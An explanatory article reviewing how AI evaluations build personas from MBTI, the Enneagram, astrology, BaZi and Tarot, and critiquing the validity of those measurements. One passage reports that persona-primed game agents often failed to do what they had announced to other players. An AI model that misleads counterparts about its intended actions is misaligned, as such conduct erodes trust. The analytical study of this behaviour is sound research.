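# Personas from MBTI, the Enneagram, astrology and Tarot in AI evaluation

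## What does an evaluation do when it gives a model a personality type?

A personality typology sorts people into a fixed set of kinds, such as the sixteen types of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) or the twelve signs of the zodiac. Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have used several of these typologies to make personas. A persona is a description of a character that the model must play or a user that it must serve. The evaluation tests how the model answers when given the persona. Often the researchers want to know whether a model can take on values other than those it expresses by default.

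### From type label to conclusion

A researcher can tell a model that it is an INTJ, one of the sixteen MBTI types, and then ask about its values. *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents* (Besta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) includes a prompt that assigns the type. It begins "Answer as if you had an INTJ personality type" and adds that the type's strengths and weaknesses should show in the answer. The prompt then gives four sample statements, one for each letter, each with a short justification and a rating on a seven-step scale from "Agree" to "Disagree". It ends with a statement for the model to rate, which in the printed example is about the fear of promoting oneself to strangers. To ask about values instead of personality, the researcher can replace that statement with items from a values questionnaire, such as the one in *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026). There, the model reads forty short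 descriptions of people and rates from 1 to 6 how well each fits its own approach.

The typology supplies only a four-letter label, such as INTJ. The researcher can either write a description of the type or leave the model to fill one in from its training data. Besta and colleagues tried both. Their shortest prompt only names the type, as in "Respond from an ISFP perspective". Their longest never names the type, but describes in seven paragraphs a person who thinks several steps ahead, has little patience for small talk and sometimes overlooks the emotional needs of a team.

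The label and content can also be mismatched by accident. The heading of the printed INTJ example reads "INFJ", and the third sample answer begins "As a feeling personality", although the T in INTJ stands for thinking. The mistake may exist only in the appendix, but a model that received that text got the label of one type and the sample answers of another.

The model then gives its ratings. Models choose their words partly at random, so a single run is weak evidence and researchers repeat the question. Besta and colleagues put each test item to the model five times, and *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) ran each prompt 100 times. Researchers average the ratings into a score for each value and compare the scores with those of the same model without a persona. From the same scores, they may draw a modest conclusion (this prompt changes the model's ratings) or an ambitious one (this model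 adapts its values to the people it serves).

### Three uses of a type

The INTJ prompt assigns the type to the model. Other studies have the model take the typology's own test, so the type is a result rather than an instruction. *Do LLMs Possess a Personality?* (2023) did this with MBTI questions, and *When Personality Meets Quantization* (2026) applied the MBTI to models compressed by storing their internal numbers less precisely.

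Besta and colleagues prime a model with a personality type, then give it the 60-item test from 16Personalities, a popular website with its own questionnaire. The site returns four scores from 0 to 100, one for each pair of letters. The personas' scores differed clearly on three of the pairs and less clearly on sensing against intuition. This is a useful check that the prompt worked, but it is close to circular, since a model just told that it prefers solitude will naturally answer that it avoids parties. We can't infer anything about the model's values from such answers.

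An evaluation can also use a type to represent the model's user. The clearest example is *Evaluating Steerability in Large Language Models* (2024) by Plastic Labs, a company that builds AI systems that adapt to their users. The company drew 100 personas from MBTI, the Enneagram, the zodiac, Tarot and the Big Five, a trait model that psychologists do accept. For each persona, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote thirty statements the persona would agree with and thirty it would reject. An ESTJ, for instance, likes an efficient system for managing money and will not put relationships ahead of strict deadlines. The model under test saw a few of these statements and had to predict whether the persona would agree with others. It did not need to know that the persona was an ESTJ, because GPT-4o had already used the type to write the answer key, without input from any real ESTJ.

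The Plastic Labs prompt looks much like an assigned persona, because the model must role-play someone who agrees with some statements and disagrees with others. But a model that fails at an assigned persona just plays an INTJ badly, whereas a model that misjudges its user gives that user the wrong help. Traits can serve the same purpose as types here. *Can LLMs Discern the Traits Influencing Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats a user's personality traits as the hidden source of the user's stated preferences.

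### Where the four typologies come from

Katharine Cook Briggs and her daughter Isabel Briggs Myers built the MBTI during the Second World War from Carl Jung's 1921 book *Psychological Types*. Neither had formal training in psychology. A questionnaire places each respondent on one side of each of four pairs: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving. The four letters together make one of sixteen types, such as INTJ (introverted, intuitive (N), thinking, judging).

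The Enneagram has nine types, each with its own core fear and desire. Type 5, the Investigator, wants knowledge and self-sufficiency. The spiritual teacher Óscar Ichazo and the psychiatrist Claudio Naranjo developed its modern form around 1970. People find their type with a questionnaire or by recognising themselves in a description. Many add a "wing", a neighbouring type that influences the main one, so 8w7 means an Eight with some traits of a Seven.

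Western astrology inherited its twelve zodiac signs from Babylonia and assigns a person's sign by the sun's position at birth. BaZi, the Chinese "eight characters" or Four Pillars of Destiny, represents the year, month, day and hour of birth with two symbols each, and practitioners read character and fortune from the combination. It has hundreds of thousands of possible charts rather than a short list of types. In *BaZi-Based Character Simulation Benchmark*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that converts a person's birth date and time, birthplace and gender into a BaZi chart, and then converts the chart into a persona prompt.

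Tarot began as a card game in fifteenth-century Italy, and French occultists began using it for divination in the eighteenth century. The deck has 78 cards, and the 22 in the major arcana, such as the Magician and the Hermit, serve as character types. A person gets a card by drawing from a shuffled deck or, in some books, by adding up the digits of their birth date.

### What a score has to show

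Introversion is a construct, a quality that psychologists cannot observe directly and try to measure through things they can observe, such as answers to questions. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use "construct" for language models only to mean systematic patterns in a model's responses, without claiming that a psychological state lies behind them. They also leave open whether "personality" or "values" means the same thing in a model as in a person, a question they call construct equivalence.

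Any measure of a construct needs both test-retest reliability and construct validity. Test-retest reliability is how closely results agree when the same subject takes the same test again. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended construct. A measure can be reliable and have no construct validity. For example, a person's zodiac sign comes out the same every time, but this stability is not evidence that the sign is connected with character.

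*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics tests to explain two of the several kinds of evidence for construct validity. If the benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, models that do well on one should do well on the other, and that agreement is convergent evidence. But if MATH scores track scores on geography trivia just as closely, MATH may be measuring general skill at benchmarks. Discriminant evidence rules this out by showing that a test does not correlate with tests of other things. Another kind, predictive evidence, connects the score to later behaviour. A benevolence score should agree with a second measure of benevolence, correlate much more weakly with measures of unrelated qualities, and predict to some degree who actually helps.

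Evaluations of language models often lack evidence that they measure what they claim to measure, with or without personality types. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and described each as a chain from a phenomenon of interest, to a task that stands in for it, to a metric that scores the task, to a claim. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark had construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A type persona adds a step at the start of the chain, because the evaluation also depends on whether the type description means what the researcher takes it to mean.

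### Types, traits and values

A personality type places someone in a category, whereas a trait is a matter of degree. Besta and colleagues show how to convert one into the other by rewriting MBTI as continuous scales. A person's introversion and extraversion become shares that add up to 1, and the larger share determines the letter. People with introversion shares of 0.49 and 0.51 therefore get different letters although they are almost alike, while people with shares of 0.51 and 0.95 both get an I. The same effect appears in models. In *Do LLMs Possess a Personality?*, a short role description changed the model Bloom from an ISTJ to an INTP, and the change depended on a single question.

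The Big Five is the best-supported trait model in psychology. It scores each person on five scales (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and has no types.

Values describe what a person thinks is important, whereas traits describe how the person tends to behave. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguished ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible aims side by side and conflicting aims opposite each other, so benevolence is opposite achievement and power. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) explains that a later version of the theory divides the same circle into nineteen narrower values.

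The usual instrument is Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person with a certain aim, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much that person resembles them. One version has 40 items for the ten values, and another has 57 for the nineteen. The researcher averages the ratings for each value's items, then adjusts for how high the respondent's ratings are overall, since a person who gives almost everything a 5 has expressed no priorities. Some evaluations use dilemmas instead. *PersonaManifold* (2026) includes one in which an employer offers a move to a country with better career prospects but fewer personal freedoms, while the family would rather stay, and the model picks one of four responses.

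No MBTI letter corresponds to a Schwartz value, but type descriptions contain value words, which are spread unevenly across the types. The ESTJ description by Besta and colleagues includes the phrase "you value tradition and loyalty", while their INTJ description has nothing about tradition. If an ESTJ persona scores high on tradition, the model may just be repeating its prompt.

### Value adaptation

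Value adaptation is a change in the values a model expresses or acts on, towards those of the persona or user it was given. Movement is how far the model's value scores shift under a persona, in any direction. Adaptation gain is how much closer the persona prompt brings those scores to the values the persona should have.

Suppose a model rates power at 2 without a persona, and the people the persona represents rate it at 3. A prompt that pushes the model to 5 moves it three points, but the model started one point from its target and is now two points away, so the gain is negative. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, discuss this distinction under the heading "Movement Is Not Fidelity" and recommend comparing the model with independent human evidence before and after the prompt. Movement is much easier to measure than fidelity because it requires no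 facts about any human group. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, for example, define steerability by how far prompts can shift a model's behaviour from its baseline.

Measuring gain does require targets. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) gave the 57-item questionnaire to 959 people from a nationally representative American sample and used their actual profiles as the targets for the model to adapt to. To set a target for an INTJ, a researcher would have to know what INTJs value, and suitable data are scarce. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) recorded MBTI types, Big Five scores and answers to 25 value dilemmas from the same 46 people, an average of fewer than three per MBTI type. Plastic Labs has a target to score against, but GPT-4o wrote it,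 so a high score shows that a model has matched GPT-4o's description of an ESTJ.

### What "pseudoscientific" means

Critics call all four systems pseudoscientific, though the word fits some better than others. A claim is pseudoscientific if its supporters present it as scientific but do not test it fairly, or keep making it after it has failed fair tests.

MBTI is the closest to ordinary psychology. Because it rests on a questionnaire, anyone can give it to the same people twice, compare the results with Big Five scores, or check whether they predict anything. MBTI has at least been tested in these ways, though the results have mostly been disappointing. The Enneagram has questionnaires too, but they were developed after the types, and its account of core fears and desires goes well beyond what they could establish.

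Astrology assigns a type without measuring the person. Its claims can still be tested, for example by checking whether people born under Scorpio differ from everyone else. Zheng and colleagues accept that astrological indicators lack predictive validity, and they present BaZi as a way to generate characters "without metaphysical claims". But they also report that their system predicts events in real celebrities' lives better from the true birthday than from somebody else's, which is a claim about people. Tarot does not measure the person either, and a second draw will usually produce a different card. Many tarot readers offer the cards only as a prompt for reflection, and so make no scientific claim. Those who say the draw reveals character do make one, and it is false.

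Plastic Labs states that it does not endorse the scientific validity of the typologies it chose. That is a fair defence of the prompts, because an instruction to play a Scorpio is neither true nor false. It does not justify conclusions about how well a model adapts to real users, because those depend on whether the personas resemble real users.

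## How do AI evaluations use MBTI and the Enneagram, and why do their authors choose them?

In 2023 researchers mostly wanted to know which type a model already was. In *Do LLMs Possess a Personality?*, Keyu Pan and Yawen Zeng gave six models 93 two-option MBTI questions and took the option each model rated more probable as its answer. The six models had six different types, including ENTJ for ChatGPT and INTJ for GPT-4. Pan and Zeng concluded that MBTI could serve as "a rough indicator" for language models, although one of their headings reads "The MBTI itself is just pseudo-science". In *Machine Mindset* (2023), Cui, Lv and colleagues tried to build the type into the model. They had ChatGPT write pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, one for each side of a letter pair, and used the answers to fine-tune (train further) a separate model for each of the sixteen types, in English and in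 Chinese. They then tested these models with a reworded MBTI questionnaire, but warned that its results were not definitive.

### Types in the prompt

Later researchers have often put the type in the model's prompt and looked for effects on more than its questionnaire answers. Besta and colleagues assigned each of the sixteen types to agents running on models such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B. Their controls were the same models with no persona and the same models told to be an expert in the task.

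In one experiment, the agents wrote stories from 100 prompts that Reddit users had posted, and another model scored them. Agents with a Feeling type wrote more emotional and more personal stories, with happier endings, than agents with a Thinking type or either control. The agents' stories were also more cohesive than human ones, but so were the controls' stories, so personality type explains little of that difference.

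The published story prompt makes the emotional difference less impressive. Before writing, the agent must complete a sentence that begins "I am a(n) [your personality type] and", and must then refer to its personality traits while it plans the story. An agent that has just declared itself a Feeling type and been told to use its traits will naturally write with more feeling. The experiment shows that a model can turn a type into a writing style when explicitly instructed to.

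The other main experiment used games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Before each choice, the agents exchanged one non-binding message. With GPT-4o, Thinking agents defected in about 90% of rounds and Feeling agents in about 50%. Thinking agents also changed strategy less often (a rate of 0.07, compared with 0.16 for Feeling agents). Introverted agents did what they had announced 54% of the time and extraverted agents 33%.

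Of the MBTI results here, these come closest to values, because cooperation and honesty are things an agent acts on. But the prompt told every player to get the highest possible reward and not to aim for fairness or cooperation, so a Thinking type may defect because it is selfish or because it follows instructions more closely than a Feeling type does. The honesty result is more interesting because introversion does not mean honesty, so the agents were not simply repeating the definition of their type. The gap also appeared in every game that Besta and colleagues plotted, while the other letter pairs made smaller differences that varied from game to game. It is hard to know how much weight these results deserve, because the paper presents "representative results" and leaves out data without "relevant insights", so readers cannot tell how many comparisons showed no difference. Priming also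 made little difference on standard benchmarks of factual recall and reasoning.

A type can also supplement a persona that already has a detailed description. In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Peng and Chen (2026) wanted to know how well models play characters they have not read about. They replaced the characters' names with a placeholder in two benchmarks of fictional characters, so that the model had to rely on the profile in the prompt. GPT-4o's average score for consistency with the character fell from 2.88 to 2.79 on a five-point scale, while the scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B hardly changed.

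They then added a four-letter type to the anonymous profile, with a paragraph explaining the letters. The type came from the model's own answers to the 16Personalities test while in character, an interview that Gemini scored, or fans' votes on the Personality Database website. GPT-4o's consistency rose from 2.80 to 2.98 with the type from its own test answers. With the fans' type it rose to 2.88, from a slightly different starting point because that comparison covers only characters the database lists. Gemini gained between 0.01 and 0.04, and Llama lost about 0.01. Peng and Chen write that personality information "consistently improves" role-play, which fits the GPT-4o results but overstates those for the other two models.

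On the other benchmark, a model judge preferred answers with a type more often than answers without one. Two psychology graduate students who knew the Harry Potter books did too, for five of the benchmark's characters. Their agreement with each other was modest, with a kappa of 0.42 on one task and 0.31 on the other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

On GPT-4o, the type that the model worked out from a character's profile helped at least as much as the fans' type. This is strange, because the model's type adds no facts to the profile. It may focus the model on what the profile implies, or the extra text may encourage livelier acting. The biggest gains were in human-likeness, variety of expression and behaviour in character. In the printed example, Draco Malfoy starts crossing his arms as he scoffs. Peng and Chen only compared prompts with a type to prompts without one.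 Giving some characters the wrong type would have shown whether the specific type mattered.

### Types from a model judge

A researcher can also have another model assign the type. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) gave eighteen models 21 prompts that tested reasoning, resistance to a user's false beliefs, consistency under rewording, and communication style. Claude Opus 4.1 scored the answers against written criteria and gave each model an "MBTI-analogue" type. It labelled eleven models ISTJ, five ESTJ, Llama 3.1 405B ISFJ, and GPT-OSS-20b ESTP.

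Pei and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback rewards factual, logical and decisive answers, which match the letters S, T and J. That is plausible, but the pattern could also come from the judge. Claude Opus 4.1 was the only judge and also one of the eighteen models being judged, and it gave itself an ESTJ and a perfect score for resisting false beliefs. Pei and colleagues call it "impartial", but they could not check this without a second judge. They say that the types are descriptions, not clinical diagnoses. The types are best read as shorthand for a communication style.

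Questionnaires have produced a different default type. In *The Better Angels of Machine Personality*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave a version of the MBTI to 22 open models, and most leaned towards extraversion, intuition, feeling and judging (ENFJ). In *Structured Personality Control and Adaptation for LLM Agents*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026) review earlier studies and list ChatGPT as an ENFJ in one and an ENTJ in another. These results do not strictly contradict one another, because the studies used different models or different versions of them, but a type found with one method should not be assumed to hold under another.

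Even on a single questionnaire, a model's results can change with the order of the answer options. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the options, agreement between the results (kappa) never reached 0.5 and was often close to zero, across eleven models and several wordings of the test. They therefore gave each model the test 30 times and averaged the results. The average is steadier than a single run, but the models' answers still depend on the order of the options as well as their content.

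In *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, Krabbe and Shi (2026) tested whether training a model on text from people of each MBTI type makes it better at playing those types. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B, on forum posts with MBTI labels and on everyday dialogues labelled by a classifier. Each model, with and without this training, produced 225 conversations between pairs of characters with assigned types. The characters argued about who should lead a meeting, planned the delivery of medical supplies after a disaster, or quarrelled over face masks in a supermarket. Three other models acted as judges and guessed each speaker's MBTI letters from the conversations, so it is possible to check how far the judges agree.

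The training did not help. Krabbe and Shi scored the guesses with F1, an accuracy measure on which random guessing between two balanced options scores about 0.5. For the original Ministral model, the judges scored 0.82 on thinking against feeling but only 0.60 on introversion against extraversion. After training, those scores fell to about 0.73 and 0.45. Qwen showed the same pattern. Krabbe and Shi suspect the forum posts were the cause, which taught the models a tone that did not suit the scenes. In one conversation, for example, a character criticises someone harshly and then signs off with "Love you lots!"

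The judges' disagreements make even the better scores hard to interpret. Krabbe and Shi measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual standard for a firm conclusion is 0.8, and no model reached it on any letter pair. For sensing against intuition, alpha was between 0.02 and 0.16. In one example, a character remarks that six months ago they would not have believed everyone would have to wear masks, which the definitions allow judges to read either way. Two judges took the remark as intuition because the speaker imagines a hypothetical situation, and the third took it as sensing because masks are a practical matter in the present.

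Sensing and intuition were also the least distinct pair in the questionnaire check by Besta and colleagues, so the S in the ISTJ and ESTJ verdicts is the letter that most needs an independent check. Claude Opus 4.1 is a stronger model than the three judges Krabbe and Shi used and may apply the definitions more consistently, but that would not show which reading is right.

### Types inside the model

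Besides prompting, researchers can give a model a personality through activation steering, which changes the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it writes, without retraining it. Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method on three small models in *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*. Instead of four-letter types, they worked with eight "functions" that later writers developed from Jung's theory: thinking, feeling, sensing and intuition, each in an introverted and an extraverted form.

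First they had a large Llama model write self-descriptions for more than 2,100 fictional characters, with the help of human ratings of those characters. A smaller model played each character and answered a questionnaire, which gave a score from 0 to 100 on every function. For each function the researchers took the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring characters. They recorded the model's average internal activity while it answered five open questions as each character, then subtracted the low group's average from the high group's. The result is a direction, *u*. To steer the model, they replaced its activity *A* at one layer with

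*A* + λ‖*A*‖ · *u*/‖*u*‖

where λ sets the strength and the sign of the push. Finally, the steered model took the questionnaire again without playing anyone.

Steering changed the scores for all eight functions. On Llama 3.1 8B, extraverted feeling ranged from 39.7 to 92.4, compared with 81.6 without steering. The ranges were smaller on Qwen3-8B, between 10 and 25 points. Scores mostly fell, and none rose more than 10.8 points above its unsteered level. They had little room to rise because the unsteered models already scored between 64 and 90 on every function, with answers that described them as logical, caring, imaginative and practical.

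That is a problem for four-letter types. Unsteered Llama scored 88 on introverted thinking and 82 on extraverted feeling, so it said yes to both. A test that forces a choice between thinking and feeling would give it one letter and hide the other score. Zai and colleagues avoided this by scoring each function separately. They also dropped twelve questions that leaned towards MBTI, citing its either/or categories and weak reliability, and never told the models that the test was related to Jung.

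They then tested whether a combination of two functions is the sum of its parts. They extracted a direction for each of twelve pairs, such as introverted thinking with extraverted intuition, and found the closest mixture of the two single-function directions. On Llama the mismatch averaged 0.38, where 0 is a perfect fit and 1 is what random noise gives. Mixtures of unrelated functions gave 0.77. The single directions therefore explain much of a combination but not all of it, which is slight evidence against treating a type as a set of independent functions.

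All the evidence for steering comes from the steered models' own answers. Zai and colleagues say that a higher score means the model reports a function more strongly, not that a person would notice it in the model's behaviour.

Wang and colleagues start from the same eight functions but represent them as weights that add up to 1. Each agent has a dominant function with a weight above 0.30, an auxiliary function between 0.06 and 0.30, and six others of at most 0.06. A function that suits the situation temporarily gains 0.06, and the agent later reflects on whether to keep the change. They check the resulting type with two MBTI questionnaires. Unlike a fixed label, this design lets a personality develop over time. But because the weights add up to 1, an agent can't be high on every function, whereas the unsteered models above scored high on all eight at once.

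Zhang and colleagues reported that steering a model from ISTJ to ISTP improved its score on a privacy test by about 43% and on a fairness test by about 10%, relative to its starting scores. They also ran safety tests on the sixteen Chinese and sixteen English models from *Machine Mindset*. Some links between type and safety reversed with the language. Models with more of the feeling trait did worse on privacy and fairness in Chinese but better on both in English. This reversal may reflect how each set of models was made more than it reflects the feeling trait.

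### The Enneagram

The Enneagram is much rarer than MBTI in this research. Besta and colleagues state that their method "generalizes seamlessly" to it, but their experiments concern MBTI. They represent an Enneagram type as a list of nine entries, with a 1 for the person's type and a 0 for the rest, plus optional fractions for the wings. They also translate Type 1, the Reformer, into high conscientiousness, moderate agreeableness and low emotionality, but give no supporting data. The same software could accept an Enneagram type in this notation, but they don't show that a model would play one well.

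They give a good reason for wanting to use the Enneagram, which they concede is "less analytically grounded than trait-based models". It describes what drives a person, which suits fictional characters and "value-sensitive behavior generation". Type 8 wants control and power, and Type 6 wants security. Power and security are also two of the ten Schwartz values, so the Enneagram describes people in terms closer to values than MBTI does. But a Type 8 description already contains the answers to questions about power, much as the ESTJ description did for tradition.

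The largest set of Enneagram results comes from EarthPilot's *If LLMs are all persona, whose persona are they?*, the front page of the public project Personality Bench. By June 2026 the project had given 13 questionnaires to 31 models from seven companies, for under $90. Each model answered once as itself and once as a typical human. On the Enneagram test, respondents rate how far they agree with each of 90 items. Eight of the nine flagship models scored highest on Type 5, the Investigator, with Type 1 as the strongest secondary type. The ninth, Claude Fable 5, scored highest on Type 1, followed by Type 2, the Helper.

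EarthPilot sums this up as "an Investigator with a Reformer wing". But a wing must be a neighbouring type, so the Investigator (Type 5) can have a wing of Type 4 or 6, not the Reformer (Type 1). The project found that most flagship models agree with statements about being analytical and, slightly less, with statements about being principled. This result is believable because companies want their assistants to present themselves that way. The models could answer like this without having the fear and desire that the Enneagram attributes to a Type 5 person.

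### What the scores measure

These studies all report something about personality, but their scores measure quite different things.

| Study | Where the type comes from | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|
| Besta and colleagues | Prompt | Style in stories, choices in games, and the type itself |
| Peng and Chen | Test in character, interview or fans' votes | Performance at role-play |
| Pei and colleagues | Model judge | Style of communication |
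| Krabbe and Shi | Prompt, with or without training | Whether judges recognise the type, and variety of wording |
| Zai and colleagues | Steering, by function | The functions themselves, by self-report |
| Wang and colleagues | Weights on eight functions | The type itself, and how it changes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Training, steering or questionnaire | Performance on safety tests, and the type itself |
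| EarthPilot | Questionnaire | The type itself, with values measured separately |

Only EarthPilot used a values questionnaire, a 21-item version of Schwartz's. Universalism ranked first, and power ranked last in all 31 models. But the models answered as themselves or as a typical human, without type personas. The result describes the values that models express by default, which is a useful baseline for studying value adaptation but doesn't measure it. The games come closest to measuring it, since they show personas changing what an agent does. They have no target for what a real INTJ or ENFP would do, though, so they can show that behavior changed but can't measure adaptation gain.

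Sometimes the MBTI type is only one detail in a character's profile. SOTOPIA, a simulated environment in which language agents pursue social goals through conversation, has profile fields for MBTI type, Big Five traits and Schwartz values. Many things could affect how well such an agent behaves, so a researcher would have to vary the MBTI type alone to learn whether it mattered.

### Why the authors choose MBTI

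The most common reason for choosing MBTI is that people know it. Besta and colleagues acknowledge that psychologists have criticised its validity and reliability, but choose it because it is popular, easy to use and valued for matching people to tasks. Wang and colleagues also cite its wide use. Familiarity is useful in chatbot design, because a customer may understand "INFP" more readily than five trait scores, but it doesn't show that MBTI measures personality well. Usefulness for matching people to tasks would be evidence of that, but MBTI's record in people is poor.

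In Peng and Chen's tests, MBTI seemed to improve role-play more than the Big Five did. They suspect this is because models have read so much about MBTI online that they can easily connect a type with behaviour. The comparison is weak, because the Personality Database had Big Five scores for only nine of the characters in their Chinese benchmark, against MBTI types for 43. On those characters, Gemini's consistency gained more from self-reported Big Five scores (0.06) than it had from self-reported MBTI types (0.03). Still, their explanation is reasonable, and it is a reason to expect a type label to work as an instruction, though not to trust it as a measurement.

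MBTI appeals to researchers who need personality labels because far more characters and writers are already labeled with MBTI types than with Big Five scores. Krabbe and Shi could download posts by 8,675 people, 50 from each, labeled with the writers' types. Collecting trait scores from that many people would take time and money. But the data were unbalanced. On the sensing–intuition pair, one side outnumbered the other by about seven to one. Krabbe and Shi translated posts into German and back to make more examples of the rarer side, but the ratio was still nearly four to one. They then trained a classifier on the forum posts to label the everyday dialogues, so any errors in the original labels could spread to the new ones.

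Krabbe and Shi's most direct reason for choosing MBTI is that it is simple to score. They find its either/or pairs "easier to use and to evaluate" than the continuous scales of the Big Five. A judge's guess is either right or wrong, so the researcher can count the correct ones. Zhang and colleagues make a similar case for their version of the questionnaire. Its questions force a choice between two options, which suits a model, and require only a seventh-grade reading level. These practical reasons are sensible, but MBTI's letters discard differences of degree, which makes the measurement less precise.

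Besta and colleagues propose a continuous version of MBTI, which is meant to avoid splitting people into two groups on each scale. Of the reasons covered here, only this one is properly about measurement, and it doesn't address whether the four scales measure the right qualities. Only their questionnaire check benefits, because it uses continuous scores while each agent's persona is still one of sixteen fixed types.

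Several authors defend a more modest use of the types. Krabbe and Shi treat them as experimental conditions, not psychological truth, and ask only whether a model can keep two assigned characters distinguishable. Zai and colleagues say that their results are no evidence for Jung's theory. An experiment of this kind can use any set of clear descriptions, and MBTI supplies sixteen ready-made ones. This defence holds as long as the conclusions are only about the descriptions. Besta and colleagues go further. They say that their game results "align with psychological findings" about Thinking and Feeling types, and they suggest Feeling or Introverted profiles for healthcare, which relies on the types being right about people.

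## How do AI evaluations use astrology, BaZi and Tarot?

Astrology, BaZi and Tarot can supply characters from a birth date or a shuffled deck, without a questionnaire, and a program can generate as many dates or shuffles as a researcher wants. This suited Zheng and colleagues, who wanted characters for games, stories and virtual reality. They argue that a hand-written persona prompt is too short to capture a person, and that training a separate model for each character is hard to scale.

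### From a birth date to a persona

The program converts the birth data into a BaZi chart of eight symbols, works out how the chart balances the five elements (wood, fire, earth, metal and water), and derives personality features from that balance. It also extracts tendencies in health, career, wealth and family life.

The next stage interprets the chart with three traditional tools. The Ten Gods are roles that describe how each symbol relates to the symbol for the person. ShenSha are extra markers of particular tendencies, and "pattern structures" classify the chart as a whole. Separate modules then apply this reading to five areas of life, and the system combines the results into a persona prompt. BaZi also assigns symbols to passing years, months and days, so the prompt can describe a character's fortunes in a given period as well as their temperament.

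The rules don't fully determine the character, so two models given the same birth data in an evaluation may end up playing different people. In a case file labelled with the name of Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the chart to one pattern and GPT-5-mini assigned it to another. GPT-5-mini also reached opposite conclusions from the other two about which elements favour him and where his luck is heading. Zheng and colleagues remark that such classifications usually depend on a professional consultant's experience.

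### Predicting the lives of fifty celebrities

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the system could predict events in real people's lives, not whether the characters were convincing. Their dataset, Celebrity 50, covers 37 men and 13 women from 29 countries, with birth data from the astrology website astro.com. The language model Qwen gathered their biographies and turned them into 488 multiple-choice questions about wealth, health, family, career and relationships. The sample question gives a woman's time and place of birth and asks whether she is likely to be a lawyer, a salesperson or a library clerk, or to work in real estate.

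The correct answer to each question is the one Qwen extracted from the biography. The researchers checked the questions by hand, but they acknowledge that some of Qwen's facts may be wrong. They also discarded questions that they thought traditional BaZi could not reasonably answer, which makes the test easier for BaZi than one based on randomly selected life events.

This answer key records what happened to somebody, so a BaZi reading can turn out to be wrong. That is an advantage over the answer key GPT-4o wrote for Plastic Labs. But it covers jobs and marriages, not opinions or values, so a system could get every question right and still fail to predict how the character would answer a question about loyalty.

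The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

| Setting | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: model with BaZi features | 39.3 | 42.2 | 34.0 |
| Baseline with someone else's birthday | 42.5 | 42.1 | 34.8 |
| Baseline plus written BaZi rules | 35.9 | 42.4 | 36.9 |
| Full system | 51.2 | 47.1 | 55.3 |
| Full system with someone else's birthday | 40.6 | 35.5 | 30.0 |

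Zheng and colleagues report relative improvements over the baseline of 30.3% for DeepSeek and 62.6% for GPT-5-mini. In percentage points, DeepSeek gained 11.9, GPT-5-mini 21.3 and Gemini 4.9.

One of their stated aims was to learn whether BaZi features add anything to a raw birth date. The table can't show this, because even the baseline models received the features. Besides using BaZi rules, the full system works through several stages of analysis before it answers, which gives it more text and computation to draw on. Adding the rules to the baseline prompt made almost no difference on average, so the full system's gain must come from something in the longer procedure.

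When shuffling gave it somebody else's birthday, the full system still ran every stage, but its accuracy fell by 10.6 to 25.3 points. DeepSeek fell to about its baseline, and the other two models fell below theirs. The gain therefore depended on the right birthday and can't be explained by extra text alone.

However, the right birthday could help even if BaZi is false. These people are famous, and an exact time and place of birth identifies them almost as well as a name, so a model that recognises the birth data can recall the biography. Given another celebrity's birthday, it may recall the wrong biography, which would explain why two models did worse than their baselines. Shuffling did not hurt the baseline models, which counts against this explanation. But Zheng and colleagues describe the baseline shuffle as a swap of the BaZi features with everything else unchanged, so those models may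 still have received the true date. A longer analysis also gives a model more chances to identify the person.

Zheng and colleagues don't report asking the model to name the person, which would be a simple check. They also don't report having the system write an equally long analysis of the true birth data without using BaZi, which would show what the BaZi rules contribute.

### BaZi without the celebrities

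The system correctly answered 60% of questions from the 2024 Global Fortune-Teller Championship when running on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro. This matched that year's third-place score.

*BaziQA-Benchmark* (Chen and Liu, 2026) uses five years of questions from what appears to be the same contest. Each year has eight subjects, with five four-option questions for each. Chen and Liu calculated the charts in advance, removed personal identifiers and gave the same charts to five models. Average accuracy ranged from 32.1% to 36.7%. On the 2024 questions, the best model scored 38.5%, and DeepSeek-R1 on its own scored 35.0%.

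If the 60% comes from the same forty questions, that is 24 correct answers, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. The score is still higher than that of any model in Chen and Liu's test. It is the strongest result for the BaZi system, because the subjects are presumably harder to recognise than celebrities. But Zheng and colleagues don't report a test with shuffled birthdays for the contest, so it is unclear how much of the 60% depends on the charts.

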